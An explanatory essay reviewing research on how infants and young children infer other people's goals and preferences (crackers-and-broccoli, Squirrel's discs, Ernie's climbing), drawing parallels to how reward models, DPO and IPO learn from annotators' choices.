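She may only have learned how people behave. People who look at something and reach for it usually end up holding it, and she can expect this without supposing that her father has anything in mind. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested in 2005 that infants who seem to understand beliefs may be relying on learned rules, and infants who seem to understand wants could be doing the same. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, acknowledge that much of toddlers' behaviour could be explained without assuming that they understand inner states. One-year-olds hand over objects that an adult asks for, but the adult is usually looking or pointing at the object. A toddler who comforts a crying child may only have learned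 how to stop the crying, and she tends to offer her own favourite toy.

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants understand actions as directed at goals from about nine months. On their account, an infant expects people to take an efficient route to a goal, given any obstacles. If her father's arm goes straight toward a cracker, curving only to avoid a bowl, she can tell that the cracker is his goal. If he made the same curve with no bowl there, she would be surprised. She has to consider the goal, the movement and the obstacles, but not her father's mental states.

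Henry Wellman argued that children understand wanting as an inner state well before they understand believing. He and Jacqueline Woolley told children who were nearly three what story characters wanted. The children predicted that a character would look for the thing he wanted, and would be unhappy if he didn't get it. Children seem to understand beliefs later. In the standard test, a boy doesn't see somebody move his chocolate, and most children under about four say he will look for it in the new place.

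*The practical other* (Perner, Priewasser and Roessler, 2018), the most recent of the four accounts, argues that young children explain actions by what is objectively worth doing. For example, someone goes to the cafeteria because she needs to eat and the cafeteria has food. Both are facts about the world, which a child can grasp without considering how things seem to the other person. The child still has to keep track of people's needs and abilities. A hungry man who has just had a knee operation won't walk to the cafeteria, but his hunger gives other people a reason to bring him food. Perner and colleagues think a goal has to be something worth having, not just the place where an efficient movement ends, and they criticise Csibra and Gergely for leaving out value.

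They also argue that at around four, children learn to think this way from another person's point of view. A child can then reason that if the chocolate were still in its old place, Max would have good reason to look there. If so, children should begin to understand mistaken beliefs and disagreements about what is worth having at about the same age. If Wellman is right, they should understand conflicting wants earlier.

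### Reaches and detours

*Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* (Harrigan, Hacquard and Lidz, 2018) describes a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward on how infants see a reaching hand. Infants of five and nine months watched someone reach repeatedly for one of two toys until the infants lost interest. The toys then switched places, and the hand either went to the same place as before and took the other toy, or went to the new place and took the same toy. The infants looked longer when the hand took the other toy, even though the movement was familiar. Apparently they had registered what the hand was reaching for, not just where it went. The effect was weaker at five months, and it disappeared when a mechanical grabber replaced the hand.

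Schuwerk and Rakoczy (2021), in *Social Interaction in Infancy*, describe a 1995 experiment in which Gergely's team showed infants an animated shape jumping over an obstacle to reach its goal. After the obstacle was removed, the infants looked longer when the shape still jumped than when it went straight to the goal, even though the straight path was new to them. One would expect this if infants assume that movement is efficient. Someone who thinks infants only use learned rules would have to add that they learned about efficiency by watching people and then applied it to shapes.

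Neither experiment shows that infants understand preferences. An infant can see that someone is reaching for a teddy bear without thinking that the person likes bears. *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age* (Hobbs and Spelke, 2015) reviews evidence on both sides. Infants who have seen one person choose a toy don't expect a second person to choose it too, so they connect the goal with a particular person. But nine-month-olds use someone's earlier reaching to interpret her later reaching only if everyone stays in the same room, whereas an adult who thought that a woman liked bears would expect her to still like them in another room.

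### Failed attempts

When an action succeeds, its goal and its result are the same, so a child who copies it may be responding to either. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of how dogs respond to people's intentions, says researchers use failed actions for this reason. In 1995, Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something with an object. The children then did what the adult had been trying to do, although they had never seen anyone do it.

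*The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* describes a version of the task. An adult tries three times to drop a string of beads into a cup, misses each time, then hands over the beads and the cup. She also fails to slide a tube into a slightly wider one and to stack two cups. A child who only copied her movements would miss the cup too. Because a toddler might put beads in a cup without any prompting, Meltzoff also tested children who hadn't seen the attempts, and they performed the intended acts much less often.

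The result is hard to explain if children only copy what they see. It doesn't show whether they think the adult has an intention or just see where her movements were heading.

The same action can also lead infants to different conclusions, depending on what else the person could have done. In another of Gergely's studies, which Schuwerk and Rakoczy describe, an adult switched on a light with her head. When her hands were free, infants used their heads too. When her hands were under a blanket, they used their hands, as if they had concluded that she used her head only because she had to. Data on an annotator's choice between two poor answers usually don't show a constraint like the blanket, because they don't record which other answers she would have liked to pick.

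### Crackers and broccoli

A child may understand that someone wants a cracker without understanding that someone else would prefer broccoli. Repacholi and Gopnik tested this with 81 14-month-olds and 78 18-month-olds. Each child tried crackers and raw broccoli, and 93 per cent preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods. She smiled and said "Mmm!" at one, and made a disgusted face and said "Eww!" at the other. She liked the crackers in the matched condition and the broccoli in the mismatched condition. She then held out her hand exactly halfway between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" Her gesture didn't show which food she meant, so the children had to infer it from her earlier reactions.

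| Age | Condition | Children who gave her food | Gave the food she liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | Matched | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| 14 months | Mismatched | 8 | 1 (12.5%) |
| 18 months | Matched | 29 | 22 (76%) |
| 18 months | Mismatched | 26 | 18 (69%) |

The 12.5 per cent is one child out of the eight who gave the experimenter any food in the mismatched condition. Of the 81 younger children, 55 gave nothing, including 34 of the 42 in that condition. If the eight had chosen at random, there would have been only about a 3.5 per cent chance that one or none of them offered broccoli, so they probably did favour the crackers. But they may not have been typical. Repacholi and Gopnik think many of the others didn't want to share food with a stranger. They also suggest that an adult who liked broccoli may have confused some of the children, since refusals were more common in the mismatched condition.

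Repacholi and Gopnik found that success increased with age even among the 18-month-olds, so they divided the group in half. In the mismatched condition, where 69 per cent succeeded overall, seven of the 14 younger children gave the wrong food, compared with one of the 12 older ones. The best evidence that children can set aside their own taste at this age therefore comes from those 12 older children.

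Six of the older children offered the experimenter a piece of food and then took it back, which the researchers hadn't set out to measure. They did this only with food that they and the experimenter both liked. This supports the idea that the older children knew what she wanted, and these six seem to have been unwilling to part with it.

The children who passed may just have been trying to make the experimenter smile again. Repacholi and Gopnik reply that the younger children could have done the same, and that the children found her disgust funny and more interesting than her smile. This is a reasonable answer, but the children could still have learned a rule that people want more of whatever they said "Mmm!" to. The result also doesn't count against the view that children think about what is objectively worth having. Harrigan and colleagues report a point from Hannes Rakoczy's team that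 the adult's taste for broccoli doesn't conflict with the child's taste for crackers. A child could think, "Broccoli is good for her and crackers are good for me," just as different medicines might be good for different patients.

Repacholi and Gopnik acknowledge that toddlers may have a "folk gastronomy" before they have a folk psychology. Still, the older children used evidence about the other person, while the 14-month-olds seem to have relied on their own taste. A developer who assumes that users will like whatever the annotators liked makes much the same mistake.

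### Teaching infants that tastes differ

If children learn that tastes differ by seeing people disagree, it should be possible to speed up that learning. Doan, Denison and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Learning to reason about desires*, partly because a statistical model of how children learn about preferences predicted it would work. They gave the mismatched food test to 55 infants under 18 months. Fifteen passed, 34 gave the wrong food and six gave nothing.

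The 40 infants who hadn't passed received one of two kinds of training. Half watched one adult react with delight to toy dogs and disgust to toy trucks, while another adult had the opposite reactions. These infants also met an adult whose taste in food was the opposite of their own. The other half saw adults who agreed about the toys, and an adult who shared the infant's taste in food.

| Training | Passed straight afterwards | Passed the next day |
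|---|---|---|
| Adults who disagreed | 7 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Adults who agreed | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The training made no difference on the first day, when seven infants in each group passed. All 40 had just failed the test, so this is also how many can pass on a second try without learning that tastes differ. The gap the next day was large, but the researchers hadn't predicted the delay. They suggest that sleep helped the infants remember what they had learned, or that the first test served as another example of an adult with a different taste.

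Another possibility was that the infants had learned a game of always handing over the food they disliked. To check this, Doan and colleagues gave 20 new infants the same training and tested them the next day with an adult who shared their taste. Only seven gave her the food they disliked, compared with 15 in the first experiment. This makes the game explanation unlikely, though the other 13 were too few to show that the infants did better than chance.

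Doan and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, and they were already running a replication in 2015. The result is promising evidence that experience of disagreement matters, but it doesn't show whether the infants had come to think of tastes as inner states or had only learned to watch each person's reactions more carefully.

### When toddlers notice a goal but don't use it

Tests of looking and tests of helping can give different impressions of what a toddler understands. Hobbs and Spelke first repeated Woodward's experiment with eighteen 14-month-olds, using a ball and a teddy bear. The toddlers looked longer when the adult reached for the toy she hadn't chosen before, so they had noticed which toy she wanted.

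Another 18 toddlers of the same age saw similar reaches. The toys then moved out of the adult's sight and reach, and she held out her hand and asked, "can you help me?" The toddlers gave her a toy on 72 per cent of the trials, so they were usually willing to help. But over four trials they gave her the toy she had been choosing an average of 1.28 times, and the other toy 1.61 times. A further group watched the reaches until they lost interest, as in the looking experiment. They gave her the chosen toy 1.83 times and the other toy 1.28 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two-year-olds more often gave her the toy she had chosen, although not reliably on the first request.

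Hobbs and Spelke tested whether the 14-month-olds knew which toy the adult wanted but preferred to see her play with something new. They let her see the toys and reach towards one of them while she asked for help. The first time they gave her anything, 24 of 36 toddlers gave her the toy she was reaching for. Whether she had chosen that toy or the other one earlier made no clear difference. The toddlers were therefore willing to give her what she was trying to get, but they took little or no account of her past choices.

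One explanation is that 14-month-olds attribute goals to people but not lasting preferences. Another is that they may not fully understand helping, which requires adopting someone else's goal. A third possibility is that they remember the earlier choice but can't use it while deciding what to do. Hobbs and Spelke argue against this because the earlier choice should then have made a difference when it agreed with the current reach, and they found no such effect. But with only 18 toddlers in each condition, they could have missed a modest one.

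Hobbs and Spelke's results are also hard to reconcile with a study they cite by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues. In that study, ten-month-olds preferred a character who cleared the way to a toy that another character had chosen before, which suggests the infants remembered the choice and expected it to last. Hobbs and Spelke reply that infants might just like characters whose actions fit together.

An earlier choice is evidence of what someone wants now only if their preferences haven't changed. Developers make this assumption whenever they train a reward model on comparisons that annotators made months ago.

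### Which results have held up

Woodward's finding has the most support. Hobbs and Spelke repeated it with 14-month-olds, and other researchers have found the same pattern in three-month-olds who had some practice at reaching. For failed attempts, *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children* cites a later study by Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello, who also found that 18-month-olds understand what a person was trying to do.

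The younger infants' failure on the food test has also been replicated, but less strongly. Across Doan and colleagues' two experiments, 24 of the 76 infants (32 per cent) who gave the adult something before training gave her the food she liked, well above the one in eight of the original study but still clearly below half. Gopnik worked on both this study and the original, so the replication isn't fully independent. The older children's success is less secure, since Hobbs and Spelke cite two later studies that found it to be fragile.

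Schuwerk and Rakoczy describe a serious replication crisis in infant psychology, but it concerns experiments that seemed to show that infants understand how other people represent the world, including false beliefs. They say researchers widely accept that infants have a basic understanding of goals. That consensus doesn't replace replication, but the findings on goals and tastes rest on different experiments, so the failures with false beliefs aren't evidence against them. Replication results have varied for other findings about infants too. A study of over 2,500 infants in many laboratories confirmed that infants prefer the way adults talk to babies, while a careful study failed to replicate the finding that newborns imitate faces.

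### Wants that cannot both come true

Conflicting wants are a better way to test Wellman's account against that of Perner and colleagues. In 2013, Beate Priewasser, Johannes Roessler and Perner did this with a game in which three children took turns throwing dice and collecting beads. The first to fill her stack won, and a player could take beads from a common supply or from another player. Taking a rival's beads makes sense only if one accepts that the two players want incompatible things. If young children think that a goal must be objectively worth reaching, they should find this puzzling, because it can't be objectively good both to fill a stack and to empty it.

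Children who passed a false-belief test took beads from rivals two and a half times as often as children who failed it. Perner and colleagues predicted this difference. Wellman's account gives no obvious reason for understanding false beliefs and understanding conflicting wants to go together, since children should understand conflicting wants first. But children who pass false-belief tests also tend to be older and better at planning and self-control, and either difference could make them play more aggressively.

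Earlier studies that asked children directly about conflicting wants had mixed results. In one by Chris Moore and colleagues, three-year-olds played a jigsaw game in which they came to need a different colour of card from their opponent. Only seven of 20 correctly said what the opponent wanted now and what they themselves had wanted before. Rakoczy's team told children of three to three and a half about two characters in the same boat who wanted to go to different places, and the children could say where each wanted to go. But in a game with stickers, they were right only about 55 per cent of the time.

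Harrigan and colleagues thought children might have failed because the games were confusing. They also noticed that some of the successes didn't involve a real conflict. If a mother wants her son to go to bed while he is watching television, he can still go to bed later. So in their first experiment they told 44 three-year-olds stories such as one about Megan, whose mother tells her to stay in the shopping cart. Megan climbs out to get some cereal, and a puppet says that her mother wants her to be sitting in the cart *right now*. When the character had disobeyed, children accepted true statements like this 79 or 93 per cent of the time, depending on the type of story, and false ones 18 or 14 per cent of the time.

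In the second experiment, 43 three-year-olds played a card game against a puppet called Froggy. The colour of each card determined who could put a stamp on their paper. Before the experimenter turned over a card, another puppet said which colour Froggy or the child wanted, and the child said whether this was right.

| Who would get to stamp | Accepted "Froggy wants" that colour | Accepted "You want" that colour |
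|---|---|---|
| Only Froggy | 74% | 15% |
| Only the child | 13% | 80% |

The children had no trouble saying that Froggy wanted a card that would be bad for the children themselves. When a colour would let both players stamp, most children consistently said that neither player wanted it, apparently because they treated the game as a contest. This is hard to explain if they judged wants by what was objectively good, since a stamp for each player looks like the best outcome.

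A defender of the objective-worth account could reply that the children only needed to work out what was good *for* each player. A brown card is good for Froggy because he gets to stamp, and a blue card is good for the child. But if a three-year-old can reason like this, she should also see that taking her beads is good for her rival, so the bead game should not puzzle her. Defenders of the account need to explain why she can reason this way about cards but not about beads.

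One possible explanation is that the bead game measures how children use their understanding as well as what they understand. *Competition in Early Childhood*, a 2026 review of 56 studies, includes one in which three-year-olds could represent competing desires but didn't consistently take them into account when choosing how to compete. The 14-month-olds who noticed which toy an adult wanted, but didn't hand it to her, may have had a similar difficulty. If this explanation is right, the bead game gives little reason to doubt that three-year-olds understand conflicting wants.

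Perner and colleagues have other evidence, but it is less informative about wants. In one study, a puppet asked for a "heku", a made-up word, and children could hand over an apple or a strange inedible object. Even when they knew the puppet was very hungry, younger children chose the strange object, while most five-year-olds chose the apple. The younger children may have understood the hunger but assumed that a new word must name the thing they had no word for.

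In another study, a mother puts sweets on a high shelf and her tall son takes them to his room. She mistakes him for his little sister, who can't reach that shelf. Many children wrongly say that the mother thinks the sweets are in the girl's room, and they make the same mistake when asked where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead. This supports the claim that children work out what others believe by imagining that things were different, but it doesn't show how they understand what others want.

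Overall, the direct questions favour Wellman's view that children understand conflicting wants before false beliefs. The evidence isn't decisive, partly because Harrigan and colleagues left out ten children who couldn't learn the card game's rules, and they recognise that the rest may have been more advanced. The children were also nearer four than three on average, so some might have passed a false-belief test. A better experiment would give the same children a false-belief test, the bead game and questions about what each player wants. If children who fail the false-belief test can still say that a rival wants their beads, understanding conflicting wants doesn't depend on understanding false beliefs.

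## How children infer a preference from the options available

In the experiment with crackers and broccoli, the adult smiled at the food she liked, so a child who watched her face knew what to offer. Often people take something without showing whether they like it, and an onlooker has to judge partly from what else they could have taken. In *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) tested whether young children take these alternatives into account.

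### Five discs from three boxes

Three- and four-year-olds watched a puppet called Squirrel look into a box of toys, take out five red discs and play happily with them. The box held only red discs for some children, equal numbers of red discs and blue plastic flowers for others, and 18 per cent discs and 82 per cent flowers for the rest. The experimenter then set out a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and asked the child to give Squirrel the one he liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time.

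| Share of red discs in the box | Average times children picked the red disc, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1.29 |
| 18% | 1.67 |

A child who guessed at random among the three toys would pick the disc 0.67 times on average. Squirrel behaved the same way whichever box he had, so the children must have been responding to the toys he left in it.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes a second experiment, with toddlers aged 18 to 24 months. An adult took five toys of one kind from a box where that kind made up either 18 or 82 per cent of the toys, and played with them just as happily in both cases. The toddlers inferred that she preferred that kind only if it was the scarce one. Kushnir and colleagues infer that seeing the adult choose a toy consistently, or spend time enjoying it, wasn't enough to make children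 think she preferred it.

### How much five discs should count

Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, explain these results with the mixed multinomial logit, a model that economists have used to predict which cars, telephone services and refrigerators people choose. It combines the logistic rule from reward models, using utilities in place of scores, with a prior, which describes how probable different preferences are before anyone has seen a choice. Their prior is a bell curve centred on zero, so mild likes and dislikes are common and extreme ones are rare. The child then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each possible preference by the probability of the observed choices given that preference.

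Suppose Squirrel is either indifferent between the toys or prefers the red discs, in which case he is nine times as likely to take any given disc as any given flower. In the formula, this preference is a utility gap of ln 9, or about 2.20. Suppose also that he puts each toy back before drawing again, so the proportions in the box stay the same.

With the half-red box, an indifferent Squirrel draws a disc half the time, so the chance of five in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If he has the ninefold taste, he draws a disc with probability 9 × 0.5 / (9 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.9, and the chance of five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. Five discs are about 19 times as probable if he has the taste. The same calculation applies to the other boxes, including the one with 82 per cent in the toddler experiment.

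| Share of red | Chance of five discs if indifferent | Chance with a ninefold taste | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 82% | 0.37 | 0.89 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.031 | 0.59 | 19 |
| 18% | 0.00019 | 0.13 | 680 |

Even a Squirrel who loves red is unlikely to draw five red discs from the box that is 18 per cent red, but the draw is strong evidence that he loves red because a Squirrel who doesn't care is much less likely to make it. If a child starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that Squirrel loves red, her estimate should stay at 10 per cent after he takes five discs from the all-red box. It should rise to about 68 per cent if he draws five red discs from the half-red box, and to about 99 per cent if he draws them from the 18 per cent box.

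The real model considers every strength of taste, not just two. Five red discs out of five always fit a stronger taste for red at least as well as a weaker one, so without a prior, the best-fitting taste for either mixed box would be infinitely strong. The same happens with a reward model when every annotator picks poem A. *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, an earlier paper by Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, sets the variance of the prior at 2. With that value, the most probable taste for red over blue is about eightfold for the half-red box and 24-fold for the 18 per cent red box, while the all-red box gives no preference.

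### Whether children do the arithmetic

The earlier version of the model fitted the children's choices closely, with a correlation of 0.93. It had only one adjustable number, the variance, and any value above 1 worked about equally well, so Lucas and colleagues didn't get this fit by trying many settings.

The clearest mismatch was in the all-red condition, where the model predicts that children will pick among the three toys at random, but they picked the disc nearly half the time. This may have been chance, since the difference wasn't statistically significant. Lucas and colleagues also suggest that Squirrel could have left the box alone, so by taking discs he chose them over whatever else he might have done. Adding one unseen option to each of his choices raised the correlation to 0.95. They thought of this after seeing the data, but it can be tested. If the experimenter makes it clear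 that Squirrel has to take something, children should stop favouring the disc.

Kushnir and colleagues had proposed a simpler account, in which children notice that a selection doesn't look random and conclude that the person has a preference. On that account a child judges only whether there is a preference, whereas the logit model also gives its strength. Lucas and colleagues describe a then-unpublished experiment by Jane Hu and others that tried to distinguish between the two accounts. A puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet chose B more times in total, but 86 per cent of the 31 preschoolers said it preferred A to B.

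This is difficult to explain with the yes-or-no account. But a child could also give the right answer without assigning utilities, by noticing that the puppet always took A and only sometimes took B. It is also unclear whether children this young can work with proportions. In *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?*, three- and four-year-olds had to use the proportions of objects in boxes to predict which hidden sample was better, and did no better than chance. Perhaps the children who watched Squirrel just noticed that there were lots of flowers and that he didn't want any.

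Lucas and colleagues say their analysis doesn't commit them to any procedure in the child's head, only to the idea that whatever children do solves the problem well. The model's good fit is therefore evidence about what children conclude from choices, but much weaker evidence about how they reach that conclusion.

### What a behaviourist can accept

The contents of the box affected which preference the children inferred. Four-year-olds therefore take the available options into account, and avoid the mistake of inferring a preference from the selected item alone.

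Behaviourists also take the available options into account. Samuelson's weak axiom already considered what a consumer could have bought instead. A behaviourist can say that Squirrel is disposed to take more discs than expected from their share of the box, and that he will do the same with the next box. She has to count the flowers in the box, but she doesn't have to suppose that anything is going on in Squirrel's mind. Lucas and colleagues describe children as learning about mental states, but their equations would be the same if a utility were only shorthand for a pattern of choice.

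A reward model learns from more than the selected item, because each training pair includes the rejected answer. Training on a log of the answers people used would be closer to the mistake of considering only the selected item, if each person saw only one answer. A user who copies the only answer on the screen is like Squirrel with the all-red box, except that she could have closed the window without copying anything.

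### One taste for everybody, or one each

Lucas and colleagues also use their model to explain why 14-month-olds offered crackers to the adult who liked broccoli, while most 18-month-olds gave her the broccoli. They suppose that a child weighs the hypothesis that everyone shares the same preferences against the hypothesis that each person has their own. On their account, the older children may just have seen enough choices to give up the first hypothesis, without having acquired a new ability.

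It can be reasonable to start with the hypothesis that preferences are shared, even when it is false. Suppose a girl picks crackers over broccoli 80 per cent of the time and her brother does so 60 per cent of the time. After ten choices each, she has picked crackers eight times and he has picked them six times. If every rate of picking crackers was equally probable beforehand, these choices are about 1.4 times as probable if the children share one rate as if they have separate rates. The separate-rates hypothesis is penalised for spreading probability over more outcomes that didn't occur, such as the girl always picking crackers and her brother never picking them. Statisticians call this penalty the Bayesian Occam's razor. If the same percentages hold after 100 choices each, the evidence favours separate rates by about 19 to 1.

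Lucas and colleagues simulated a child who observed her own choices and those of a parent and a sibling with broadly similar tastes. She saw ten times as many of her own choices as of anyone else's. Under the shared hypothesis, the adult's liking for broccoli is pooled with observations that are mostly of the child choosing crackers, so crackers are still the best guess. Under the individual hypothesis, only the adult's own behavior is relevant, so the best guess is broccoli. As observations accumulated, the simulated child switched from crackers to broccoli.

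The explanation makes the younger children's behaviour look sensible, but the researchers had to choose the foods, their features and the family's tastes. When they gave the two hypotheses equal prior probability, the simulations predicted that children would offer crackers more often at first and less often later. The original experiment did not show this pattern, but it tested only two ages. Starting the simulated child with 90 per cent confidence in shared tastes brought the predictions closer to the real children's behaviour.

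Better support comes from experiments that change what children see. Under the model, a child who sees more disagreement should learn sooner that tastes differ, and the infants whom Doan and colleagues trained with disagreeing adults did better the next day. Lucas and colleagues also cite a study by Lili Ma and Fei Xu, in which an adult took a boring toy from a box six times. When the box held mostly exciting toys, 16-month-olds later offered her a boring toy in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent when the box held only boring toys. They still offered the boring toy less than half the time, and the difference at this age isn't firmly established.

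Older children sometimes infer that a preference is shared rather than individual. In *When Choices Are Not Personal* (Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues, 2015), preschoolers watched one or two demonstrators choose from boxes with the same three proportions. The children took one demonstrator's choices as a sign of that individual's taste. When two demonstrators made the same selection, the children expected others of the same kind to share the preference. They expected a different kind of character to share it only if both demonstrators had picked out the scarce toy.

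Even two-year-olds can use one person's taste to predict another's. In a study by Christine Fawcett and Lori Markson, two adults disagreed about a series of objects, with one liking the same things as the child. Each adult then praised a new object that the child couldn't see. When the new objects were toys like the earlier ones, or something similar such as books, children chose the one praised by the adult who shared their taste, but they showed no consistent pattern when the objects came from a very different category. Lucas and colleagues compare this to systems that recommend films based on the ratings of people with similar tastes.

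A reward model that gives each answer one score for all annotators assumes that they share the same preferences. More data cannot change this assumption, because the model has no way to represent differences between annotators. To test it, the developer would have to record who made each choice and collect enough choices from each person.

Developers can choose an option between the two extremes. Lucas and colleagues mention a common version of the logit model in which people's preferences vary around a population average estimated from the data. They didn't need it for experiments with only two actors. With this model, an annotator who has compared three pairs would get scores close to everyone else's, while one who has compared 3,000 would get scores that depend mainly on her own choices. When each person has made only a few choices, pooling is as reasonable for a developer as it is for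 a 14-month-old. It is harder to defend when a small group of annotators has produced most of the data.

### What someone will climb for

Options differ in how much trouble they take to get. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I’d do anything for a cookie (but I won’t do that)*, propose that people understand each other by means of a "naïve utility calculus", in which the utility of doing something is the reward minus the cost:

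U = R − C

In one experiment, five- and six-year-olds watched a puppet called Ernie, who could climb a short box easily but got out of breath on a tall one. When a banana and a watermelon slice were both on the short box, Ernie took the banana. When the banana was on the tall box and the watermelon on the short one, he took the watermelon. He had chosen each treat once, yet 12 of 16 children correctly said he liked the banana more. In a control condition, the treats lay on the table beside the boxes, so neither was harder to reach, and only seven of 16 children gave that answer. The samples are small, and guessing would produce 12 or more correct answers about 4 per cent of the time.

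Suppose climbing the short box takes Ernie 1 unit of effort and climbing the tall box takes 4. His first choice shows that he values the banana more than the watermelon. His second shows that the difference is less than 3 units, since he wouldn't climb the extra height for the banana. The second choice therefore limits how strong his preference can be, rather than cancelling the first as it would in a simple count of choices.

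Economists make the same inference from prices, so the result fits the behavioural view well. But as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out, an action shows only that the reward was worth the effort. If Sally climbs a wall for a cookie, she may love cookies or find climbing easy. To tell which, an observer needs other evidence about how much she likes cookies or how easily she climbs.

The researchers tested whether children can use such evidence. They told the children that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers and that Grover liked both equally. Both puppets took the cookie when both treats were on the short box, and both took the cracker when the cookie was on the tall box. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, 12 of 16 children chose Cookie Monster, who had the better reason to go up. In a version with the roles reversed, 13 of 16 answered correctly. The puppets' choices were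 identical, so the children must have relied on what they had been told the puppets liked. Someone who accepted only observed choices as evidence could not have answered the question. A behaviourist can translate "likes both equally" into a claim about what Grover would choose on other occasions, but the children didn't need to see those occasions.

Children could also set up an informative choice themselves. In another experiment, the experimenter handed them a treat the puppet loved and one it liked less, and said they would find out whether the puppet could climb. Fourteen of 16 children put the treat it loved on the tall box. If they had put that treat on the short box, the puppet would have gone there whether or not it could climb.

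A developer could use the same method. Suppose an annotator picks a short answer over a long one that would take ten minutes to check. She may think the short one is better, or that the long one is slightly better but not by enough to justify the ten minutes. If the developer pays her for the time, or has someone else check the facts first, and she switches to the long answer, the effort of checking was affecting her choice.

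### Barriers, ramps and trenches

Infants seem to make a simple version of the inference before they can walk. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 80 ten-month-olds animations of a character who could go to either of two others. The character jumped a low barrier to reach one of them but refused to jump a medium barrier. To reach the other, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. It therefore jumped once and refused once for each. When it later stood between the two with no barriers, infants looked longer if it went to the one for whom it had jumped only the low barrier, which suggests they were surprised.

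Infants might have been responding to the height or speed of the jump, so the researchers repeated the experiment with ramps of different steepness and gaps of different width, and got the same result each time. Across the three experiments, infants looked for an average of 27.0 seconds at the choice of the less valued character and 21.6 seconds at the other choice. Liu and colleagues also compared several computational models and found that only one with general quantities for cost and reward could explain all their results and those of earlier studies.

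Infants could reach the right expectation more simply, though, by comparing just the two events in which the character crossed a medium barrier for one target and refused an equal barrier for the other. A later study, *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022), reports evidence against this interpretation. Its trenches were equally wide but differed in depth, so every jump looked the same but a fall into a deeper trench would have been worse. Thirteen-month-olds expected the character to prefer the target for which it had risked the deeper trench, although it never fell. Ten-month-olds didn't show this expectation consistently. The older infants seem to have considered what could have happened as well as what did, though the danger was visible and they needn't have thought about whether the character was afraid.

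Infants don't always reason this way. In an experiment in *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility*, a helper could let someone reach a goal by either of two actions, one of which saved that person more effort. The researchers did not find that infants expected the helper to choose that action.

### Constraints that people overlook

By three or four, children can infer a preference from a single choice, and they also know when not to. *Young children infer preferences from a single action* (2016) found that children were more likely to think someone preferred the worse of two toys if they had seen her take it. The study also tested whether children avoid this inference when something constrains her choice. Other studies confirm that children regard taking the only available option as poor evidence of a preference.

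But children don't always consider which options were available. In *Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice*, most of 246 children aged five to ten ignored the constraint when the choice fitted a stereotype, such as a girl playing with a doll. Perhaps they didn't look for another explanation because the stereotype already gave them one. Amemiya and colleagues found that children become more sensitive to constraints if they first see people choosing from a wider range of options.

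Annotators can usually pick only from answers that a developer's models have written. If all of those answers are long and cautious, an annotator will choose long, cautious answers even if she would much rather have a short, blunt one. Including an occasional blunt answer would give her a chance to show that preference.

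## Whether a preference model needs a hidden score

Lucas and colleagues' model of children gives every toy a utility, and a reward model gives every answer a score. Nobody observes these numbers. A developer observes only how often people pick one answer over another. Since 2023, researchers have developed training methods that use these frequencies without assuming that each answer has its own score.

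### Direct preference optimisation keeps the score

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, assumes a hidden score even though it has no separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train a language model on people's choices without reinforcement learning.

DPO works by turning an earlier result around. RLHF aims to multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the drift penalty, and rescale. Anyone who knows the probabilities before and after training can therefore work out the score:

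r(A) = λ ln(trained probability of A / starting probability of A) + c

The constant c is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between two scores. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of r, then adjusts the language model to fit the choices. For the goldfish poems, this gives the same odds as a separate reward model would.

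*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, identifies two approximations in RLHF. The first replaces preferences between two answers with a score for each answer. The second assumes that a reward model will still be accurate on the new answers the language model writes during training. DPO avoids the second but keeps the first.

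### Win rates against a fixed opponent

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation, or IPO, which drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. It trains the language model to maximise the probability that people pick its answer over one from a fixed opponent, minus the usual penalty for drifting. The opponent is typically the model that wrote the answers in the training data. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution, which is to make the trained probability of A proportional to

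starting probability of A × exp(w(A)/λ)

where w(A) is the share of comparisons that A wins against the opponent's answers.

Suppose the starting model and the opponent are each equally likely to write either goldfish poem. Half the time A meets another copy of A, which counts as an even split, and half the time it meets B and wins 75 per cent. A's overall win rate is 62.5 per cent, and B's is 37.5 per cent. With λ = 0.1, the trained model is exp(0.25/0.1), or about 12, times as likely to write A as B.

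| Choices for A | Odds of writing A with a Bradley-Terry score | Odds with IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 75 of 100 | about 59,000 to 1 | about 12 to 1 |
| 100 of 100 | no finite limit | about 148 to 1 |

A developer could get more moderate odds in the first row by raising λ, but that doesn't help in the second row, where the best-fitting score gap is infinite. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) makes the general point that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the penalty, whereas a win rate can't exceed 1.

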